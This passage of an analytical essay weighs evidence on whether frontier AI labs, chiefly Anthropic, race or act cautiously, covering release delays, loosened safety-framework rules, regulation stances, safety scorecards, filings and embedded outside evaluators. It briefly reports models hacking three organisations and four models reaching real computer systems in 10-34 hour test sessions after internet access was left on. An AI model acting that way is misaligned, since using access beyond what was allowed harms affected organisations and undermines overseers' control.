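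Withholding a model can also protect it from distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Amodei said in October that distillation was not a serious commercial threat to Anthropic, and that he worried more about copies that have a model's dangerous abilities but not its safeguards. Executives have reasons to play down commercial threats, so the release date is better evidence than his word. Anthropic opened its Mythos-class model to the public in June, which let competitors collect its answers, so fear of distillation can explain the wait only if the company's defences against it had improved by then.

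Concern about copying is a stronger explanation for the November delay, because one of the delay's stated aims is to make the new model's weights harder to steal. Theft would put a dangerous model in the wrong hands and would also give away an asset that Anthropic spent a fortune to build. A company with no interest in safety might well accept a six-week delay to prevent that loss. Delaying to improve alignment is better evidence of caution, but Amodei gives one figure for both purposes, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic would have waited for alignment alone.

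Pressure after incidents explains most of what OpenAI, Google and Meta did between August and October. Amodei denies that there was an incident, or a credible concern about one, behind Anthropic's November delay. Nolan reports that rumours circulated on the weekend before the essay that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. Those rumours can't explain the training delay, because Anthropic had told investors about it on 26 October. Two other events that Nolan mentions also came too late to explain it, since both happened in November: a coalition of critics declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

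However, Anthropic was already under pressure by October. Its models had hacked three organisations, and some of its safety researchers had publicly left. thezvi observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances that are not obvious. Because the training delay could have had many motives, it perhaps multiplies the odds that Anthropic is cautious by 1.5.

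### The market's reaction

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the day's gain was roughly $200 billion, more than twice what Anthropic had raised in its offering. If investors were reacting to the delay, it was not a financial sacrifice for the company's owners.

But the share price is a poor measure of what the delay cost. Investors had known about the delay for five weeks, so the price should already have reflected the expected loss. What they learned from the essay was the hold on releases, the staff transfers and the proposals for legislation. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds therefore had to buy the shares.

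Investors may also have bought because they thought Anthropic's technology was better than they had realised. The encryption rumours suggested this, as did Amodei's essay, which said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude was speeding up the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day as this passage drew attention. Anyone who sold because of the passage was probably reacting to what Claude could do rather than to the six-week delay.

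We can judge the motives of Anthropic's leaders by the loss they expected when they decided. In the October filing, they warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. They could not have counted on its shares rising 15.9% a month later. That rise does make future delays weaker evidence of caution, because if executives at any lab now believe that investors reward such announcements, a racing lab has a reason to make one too. The hold on general release is less open to this problem if it lasts, because the company loses income every week whatever happens to its shares.

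### Labs that have never refused

A lab can decline to release a dangerous model only if it has one. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, the model was six points behind the leader on Epoch's index. Stronger models were already available elsewhere, so withholding Muse Spark would have protected few people. Labs further behind have even fewer occasions to refuse. The exception is a lab that lets people download its weights, because users can strip out the safeguards and the lab can never take the model back. Such a lab may have good reason to withhold a model even if a lab with private weights would have no good reason to withhold an equally capable one.

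A lab's refusals should therefore be compared with the number of occasions that called for one, not the number of years it has operated. Suppose a cautious lab would hold a model back on 60% of those occasions, and a racing lab on 10%. Releasing anyway on one such occasion multiplies the odds that a lab is racing by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. Doing so on three independent occasions multiplies them by more than 11. If the lab never had such an occasion, its releases don't change the odds.

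Outsiders will miss some occasions for refusing to ship, and some refusals, as they missed the first Claude for about a year. A very careful lab might also have no refusal to report because it never trained a model that it expected to be too dangerous to sell. The clearest occasions are when the lab's own tests show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, or when an outside evaluator asks for more time. GPT-6 Astra met the first condition, because OpenAI itself rated the model's hacking abilities Critical. OpenAI postponed the model, tightened its security and then released it, which counts as a delay, not a refusal.

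## Does the lab keep its own safety rules when rivals press?

A lab that holds back one model can still release the next, especially if a rival has pulled ahead. Safety frameworks are meant to settle such decisions in advance. A published rule constrains a lab because breaking it would damage the lab's reputation. But each lab writes its own rules and can rewrite them, so outsiders have to look for changed rules as well as broken ones.

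### How to read a rule change

Labs often have good reasons to revise a framework. Tests go out of date, and a threshold that seemed clear in 2023 may turn out to be impossible to measure. A change is evidence of racing mainly if it loosens a rule that was about to constrain the lab. Outsiders can check how close the lab's models were to the relevant threshold, and whether the lab soon released a model that the old rule would have delayed. They can also check whether the lab announced the change itself. Announcing a looser rule exposes a lab to criticism, so a lab that leaves outsiders to find the change may have hoped that nobody would notice.

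Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The table lists four of these changes alongside one by OpenAI.

| Rule change | Direction | A launch that followed | How outsiders learned of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: evaluates models every six months instead of every three | Looser | New version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one week later | Anthropic announced it |
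| OpenAI, April 2025: requires fewer tests of fine-tuned models | Looser | o3, one day later | A former employee noticed it |
| Anthropic, May 2025: excludes more kinds of insider from its security standard | Looser | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Anthropic announced it |
| Anthropic, February 2026: drops its promise to pause alone | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Claude Mythos Preview, for partners only, in April | Anthropic announced it |
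| Anthropic, May 2026: redefines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from Anthropic's summary | Claude Fable 5, in June | Anthropic announced it |

The October 2024 change, which lengthened the interval between tests, looks the most innocent. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed tests. It also volunteered lapses so small that a company trying to hide its lapses would not have mentioned them. It said it had missed its old deadline by three days and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

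The change of May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded all other sophisticated insiders, and any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a lab that had found it could not meet the old standard in time would have made the same change.

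The timing of a rule change proves little by itself. Anthropic launched models about every 40 days in the year to June 2026. At that rate, almost one in five rule changes made on random dates would fall in the eight days before a launch. Labs also tend to review their rules before a major release because a stronger model raises new questions.

OpenAI made its change in a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent of the RSP. Steven Adler, the former employee, noticed that OpenAI's published list of changes didn't mention that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned versions of a model unless it planned to release the weights. The new rule is defensible for the reasons OpenAI later gave the Future of Life Institute, but leaving it off the list is harder to defend because the Financial Times had reported that same month that OpenAI was not running those tests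 on its best models.

### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

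The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is clearest for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that even the best-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal it. For itself, it promises ambitious research projects on security, central logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and published reports with outside review. It also promises to look for ways to reach the recommended level of security, but it doesn't promise to wait until it has reached that level.

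Anthropic was nearing this kind of threshold when it changed the rule. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a lower threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling out that level of capability with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. This does not prove that the company crossed the higher threshold, because METR used a more recent baseline and attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic had given up its promise to pause less than a year before that promise might have required it to do so.

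Anthropic also dropped the promise in the same month that, by Amodei's account, it had a trained Mythos-class model. It then kept Mythos from the public until June, so it is unlikely that it changed the policy to release the model sooner, as the timing might suggest.

Other parts of the RSP became stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and aims to have outsiders review these reports. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Having a risk report to check helped METR show that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's safety goals, but Anthropic describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments".

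Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the new version in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the old text read as unconditional, and called the move to a conditional policy "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

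Anthropic's old rule did leave it a way out, as Karnofsky says, but the company had to announce a revision before it could continue without the required safeguards, and it would have faced criticism at that moment. Now it can continue by default and has to decide to pause. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company has that freedom, and a racing lab would never use it. The change perhaps doubles the odds that Anthropic would race under pressure. The odds would be higher still if it had hidden the change or released Mythos to everyone the following week.

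### Clauses about rivals at the other labs

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

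These conditions would make it hard for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met most of them. The clause becomes more worrying if every lab adopts it. Suppose three labs' safeguards scored 10, 8 and 3. The two more careful labs could both drop to just above 3 if each concluded that doing so added little to the overall risk, and each might well conclude that with a reckless competitor already on the market.

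Google DeepMind's framework has a similar condition. In the first version, from May 2024, Google said that if a model reached a dangerous threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or adopt other protective measures. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more careful than the least careful rival.

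Meta's framework from the same month can have this effect without a clause about competitors. Meta promised to stop developing any model whose risk it judged critical, but defined such a model as one that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model was not unique and that the promise did not apply.

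In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached dangerous thresholds. Expert reviewers for its safety index thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and its reviewers include prominent advocates. That advocacy is a reason to treat the index's grades as opinions, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new documents.

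### Would the labs stop if their rivals did?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful developer who stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace, and loses the ability to do useful safety research. The clauses at OpenAI and Google rely on the same argument. Anthropic conceded in the RSP that this situation "has not yet arisen". Changing the rule early was more honest than breaking it in a crisis, but it also means outsiders will never see whether Anthropic would have kept the original rule.

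In Armstrong and colleagues' model, whether the labs' defence holds depends on how the rival behaves. In the earlier example, the leader was 0.1 more capable than a rival that gave up only as much safety as it needed to win, so the race was far safer if the leader refused to cut. If the rival is instead reckless, with a safety level of 0.2 whatever the leader does, a leader that insists on full safety loses and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader lowers its safety level to just under 0.3, it wins and the chance falls to about 70%. The defence is therefore correct against a reckless rival, but it justifies only as large a cut as the leader needs to stay ahead. It is also weaker for a lab in second place, because that lab would not give anyone the lead by stopping.

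Any lab can argue that it should do less when rivals are careless, and the argument will sound as reasonable from a racing lab as from a cautious one. A racing lab would find it harder to promise to do more when rivals are careful. Anthropic makes such a promise in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where it commits to following its own industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. The appendix was still in version 3.4, from July 2026. The promise's value depends on how confident Anthropic would have to be, since it can always say that it is not sure about a rival.

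Amodei's November essay makes the answer less clear. He gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first would no longer apply if every rival stopped. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined. If he would say no, competition is not Anthropic's only reason to keep developing AI.

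OpenAI has also called for coordination. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports on the plans that Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out in June in *Built for broad benefit*. They wanted it to be possible to slow frontier development "when needed", according to the report, but also listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals. The two aims are compatible only if OpenAI would delay the automated researcher when others agreed to slow down, and it has not promised that. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, has said he thinks he would advocate a pause if everyone joined. Zuckerberg has suggested that the industry need not slow down, so Meta would presumably continue.

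The Future of Life Institute points out that the pauses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the three labs defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A racing lab can make an offer with so many conditions and risk almost nothing, because it can expect that nobody will ever take it up.

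Smaller slowdowns happen more often and could provide a better test. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models, which gave its rivals a chance to pause too. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within a week. Anthropic told investors a month later about its own training delay, but gave security and alignment as the reasons, not OpenAI's pause. Neither response is strong evidence, because OpenAI had paused over its own security failure and rivals could not know how long the pause would last. If a lab announced in advance that it would match any competitor's verified pause, and then did so, that might multiply the odds that it is cautious by five or more.

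### Promises with dates attached

Outsiders can check whether a lab met a deadline without judging how dangerous its model is. The most common deadline is for publishing system cards. In July 2023 several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publish reports, including their safety evaluations, for all significant new models they released to the public.

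Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until mid-April. It said the first version was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. By then, many people had been using the model for three weeks. OpenAI also took about three weeks to publish a card for its research agent, deep research, that February. In April it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later. It had also missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework.

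A lab may publish a model card late because it was slow to write up finished tests or because it was still testing. In the first case, customers were no less safe, though outsiders could not check the results at release. In the second, the lab released the model too early. Labs could show which happened by listing each test's end date in the card. Without those dates, one late card should multiply the odds that the lab is racing by perhaps 1.2. A lab that is repeatedly late, mostly when a rival has just launched, deserves more suspicion, because writing a report on time is much easier than pausing.

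Publishing model cards on time is becoming weaker evidence of caution, because state laws now require some of this disclosure and even a racing lab will want to avoid fines. Whether a lab keeps promises that go beyond the law is still useful evidence. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable frontier model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, five days after the model's release.

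### Which laws do the labs support?

A lab's position on a law that would restrict it is evidence of its motives. A lab that would like to slow down but fears its rivals should want a law that binds them all, while one that only wants to win should prefer to stay unregulated.

Anthropic has the clearest record of supporting disclosure laws. Amodei writes that it backed those in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that in June 2025 he opposed a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years and wanted a national disclosure standard instead. He warned that companies might lose their incentive to be open as models became more powerful. Anthropic retreated from its own pause promise eight months later, which supports his general point that voluntary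 commitments can weaken.

But Amodei also said that Anthropic already published this kind of information. The laws therefore placed little extra burden on his company, while preventing its rivals from disclosing less. Both a cautious lab and a racing lab that already published the information would support them.

Opposition to a disclosure law that costs little to follow is more informative. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It argued that this would avoid conflicting requirements, a reasonable concern for a company that operates in many jurisdictions. That month Meta set up a political fund to support California candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. In New York, OpenAI praised the RAISE Act after the governor signed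 it, but the company's president, Brockman, had personally helped finance a political fund that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

A lab that supports a law may still leave its most important promises outside the law's reach. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its RSP. In a footnote to the RSP, it explains that such laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and that it wants to keep the RSP focused. thezvi takes this as proof that a lab will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and write another "for real". Outsiders should therefore check which document contains a given promise.

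The essays of 30 November 2026 concern much stronger rules. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments before a lab trains a frontier model or uses it internally, along with government or licensed testing, embedded evaluators, and a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. To pace development, he would rather limit models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards than cap computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that an agency with these powers would issue something close to a licence to train. It could stop a model before anyone outside the lab had used it.

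In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people and raising the limits as safety methods improve. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, says Anthropic is concerned with how fast AI advances and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it becomes. Their difference over enforcement matters more for judging motives. Parekh notes that OpenAI names no role for government and no enforcement. OpenAI wants shared standards so that a cautious company does not lose to a careless one, but the careless company could ignore a standard that nobody enforces.

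Amodei's proposal would restrict Anthropic far more than SB 53 does, so supporting it is better evidence of caution. But even after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, the proposal would need President Trump's signature to become law, and his administration has tried to curb state AI laws. Amodei can therefore ask for strict rules without expecting to obey them soon. The states may act first. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that they have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

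### Do the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Critics of Anthropic's support for regulation argue that it would protect the company from competitors. A large lab can afford lawyers, auditors and secure data centres more easily than a small one, so strict rules may keep newcomers out. This is what Sacks meant when he accused the company of regulatory capture. A columnist at Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, claims in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that many safety organisations have funding or personal ties to Anthropic, its founders or the effective altruism movement. He argues that if those organisations supplied the evaluators, Anthropic's associates would control the development of its rivals' models.

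Anthropic answers the first charge by saying that small companies would be exempt. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company's June proposal covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would be well below these limits, but the rules would still burden a challenger just as it became large enough to compete with Anthropic, which has had years to build the teams needed to comply.

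The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and mostly in private, whereas the public is debating AI rules openly and distrusts the industry. His description fits the essays better than the bills. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

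The worry about evaluators is reasonable because so few organisations are qualified. But outside evaluators can embarrass the companies they work with, as METR did when it found that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. Using government testers, or requiring evaluators to disclose their funding, would reduce the problem further. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create a new expert agency that would also promote competition. Hassabis has proposed a body closer to self-regulation, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the idea. Companies would probably have more influence over such a body than over a public agency, so their praise is weaker evidence that they want firm rules than support for a public agency would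 be.

None of these replies rules out that Anthropic would gain from regulation. If it would, a racing Anthropic would ask for regulation too, so general support for new rules is weak evidence of caution. Support for provisions that would hurt a large incumbent is better evidence. A company seeking protection through regulation would usually want immunity from lawsuits once it had followed the rules, and a ban on stricter state laws. Amodei opposes both. According to thezvi, he wants courts to hold AI companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, and he wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

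Even the position on state laws has a commercial side. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argues that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects to a clause in the proposed Frontier AI Act that would override state laws for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". Anthropic could more easily afford to comply with 50 different laws than most of its challengers could. But it would also have to obey the strictest of them, and it could not pay to avoid an order to stop training.

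Amodei's stated positions might raise the odds that Anthropic is cautious by a factor of 1.5. They would be stronger evidence if the company's lobbyists pushed for the same provisions in the final text of a bill, especially a power to halt training, since Anthropic would be among the first companies affected.

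## Who measures this conduct now, and what can outsiders verify?

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety. Their grades are only a partial guide to whether a company is racing, because they mostly measure how good its precautions are, and a company with good precautions may still drop them when a rival gets close.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest of these scorecards, the AI Safety Index, twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain,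 then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- |
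| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. The institute appears to round scores down, so OpenAI's 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but its score may have fallen only slightly, and a new reviewer had joined the panel, so the lower grade is poor evidence that the company became less careful.

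The index covers some conduct that helps separate racing labs from cautious ones, including outside testing before release, human uplift trials, safety research, the monitoring of models in internal use, and a company's record on safety legislation. Four other indicators concern the company's safety framework, but reviewers grade mainly what the framework contains, and a lab may break even an excellent framework. No indicator covers release dates, the share of compute devoted to safety, the size of capability steps, or refusals to ship. Anthropic therefore could not directly gain points by keeping Mythos from the public for months, although that delay is among the better evidence of its caution.

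Other indicators have little to do with racing. The domain on current harms includes benchmark scores, watermarking and users' privacy. Half of the indicators on information sharing record whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme, endorsed a statement or answered the institute's own survey, and a racing lab could do most of these things with little effort.

The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit and lets a company describe precautions outsiders didn't know about. More broadly, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor practice from poor transparency, because companies control most of the evidence. It cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also can't assess what companies spend on protecting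 their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the panel disagreed. Some reviewers are harsh critics of the industry. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's summary of the index that companies now plan to release new systems even if this is "demonstrably unsafe". The companies' ranking is therefore more informative than the grades themselves.

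The evidence also predates the Hugging Face breach, the release of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's training delay. Readers will have to wait for the next edition to learn how the labs behaved under the pressure of late 2026.

The institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is the finding most relevant to racing, but it has no separate grade. Together with the weakened pause pledges, it is a better reason for suspicion than the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, which is very weak evidence of which lab is racing.

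### Two narrower scorecards

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. It last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. SaferAI assesses how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them, and decides who is responsible. The institute assesses frameworks under the same four headings because it borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though its own panel did the grading. A company that does well on both scorecards has therefore not passed two independent tests. SaferAI's ratings are most useful for spotting a framework that has become vaguer, but like the institute's index, they cover promises better than conduct.

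AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated how leading companies try to avert catastrophic risks. When the institute published its index in July 2026, the site had not been updated since 15 September 2025. Stein-Perlman's companion site on companies' safety claims had stopped updating two weeks before that date. The institute still used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research but had to add newer work itself. The site therefore describes the labs as they were before Mythos, Astra and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise.

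### What the law makes labs disclose

Disclosure laws can make a lab publish information that it would have left out of a survey. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests and lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. State officials may therefore know more than the public about internal deployment.

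New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers safety plans and incidents. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models send detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public sees a summary at most. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to these rules as background but did not base its grades on them.

Illinois's SB 315 will add outside audits from 2028. An auditor could establish whether a lab ran the tests it had promised, which a system card often doesn't show. The value of the audits will depend on which document auditors check the lab against. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who criticised the company in October, says the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, a charge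 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could pass an audit of that framework regardless of how it used a new model internally before release.

These laws cover safety procedures, tests and incidents, but they do not require a lab to reveal its original launch date or how it divides its chips. They also may not last. Mowshowitz reports that the draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law.

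Anthropic publishes some information about unreleased models in the reports that its own policy requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's review of models before internal deployment, its monitoring of internal use and its approach to redactions. But METR found that the public version had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

Courts and regulators may eventually obtain more evidence. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death suits against AI companies have multiplied, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. The suits or the investigation could reveal launch plans or emails about shortened tests, but probably years after the event and only for the models in dispute.

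### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company faces legal risk if its share prospectus contains a false statement, so it has a strong reason to mention every danger, and a long list of dangers is weak evidence of anything. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned of catastrophic or existential risks and conceded that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, on how common long risk sections are.

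According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the filing that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, after a testing partner left internet access on. The newspaper says Anthropic had not previously disclosed these incidents. Anthropic also disclosed a delay in pretraining in the filing.

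Anthropic's S-1 filing gives one of the totals that outsiders had lacked for judging the company's staff transfers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September. The 150 product engineers Anthropic moved in August were therefore under 3% of all staff, or almost 6% of technical staff if half of the staff are technical.

Spending on safety is harder to find. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that a draft prospectus seen by Reuters did not disclose Anthropic's spending on safety research, though it warned that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic had reported in a September blog post that safety received 6% of its compute for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part of that work.

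This is the closest any large lab has come to publishing the figure outsiders want, the share of its total compute that it uses for safety. If research and development, including training, takes half of Anthropic's compute, safety gets about 3% of the total. The measurement also covers only one week. A large safety experiment or a break between training runs could raise the share, and a lab that knew which week it would report could schedule its work to improve the figure. Repeating the measurement every quarter, with a fixed definition of safety, would show whether the share falls when a rival takes the lead.

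Outsiders can also use Anthropic's accounts to judge how much a delay would hurt it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives figures from the amended filing of 2 November. Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments worth about $895 billion, almost entirely for computing power and infrastructure, and had to pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The commitments equal about 13 years of current revenue, and Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing for a long time.

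Anthropic can afford to wait a few months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and was due to receive about $79 billion from the share offering. Together, these sums would cover the next year's commitments three times over, so a shortage of money would not be a good reason to cut a test short in 2027.

Shareholder pressure would also be a poor excuse for Anthropic's conduct. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Public investors cannot outvote either. Anthropic's conduct is therefore better evidence of its founders' motives than it would be if shareholders could replace the management. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees'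 support, so the trust may not be able to restrain them.

The company also has a reason to sound less cautious to investors than to the public, so the statements it makes to both deserve the most trust. In the draft, it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive. Mowshowitz thinks the final filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and he reads it to mean that the company will not pace the frontier alone. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise includes no test that a model must pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic keeps it.

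Anthropic must now report to investors every quarter, and the reports will show changes in its revenue, costs and commitments. OpenAI is also preparing to go public, so similar figures may become available for it too.

### Evaluators with access like an employee's

Amodei and Altman both pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun doing so, and OpenAI had signed agreements for a more limited version.

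Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block publication. It can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the reasons.

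METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

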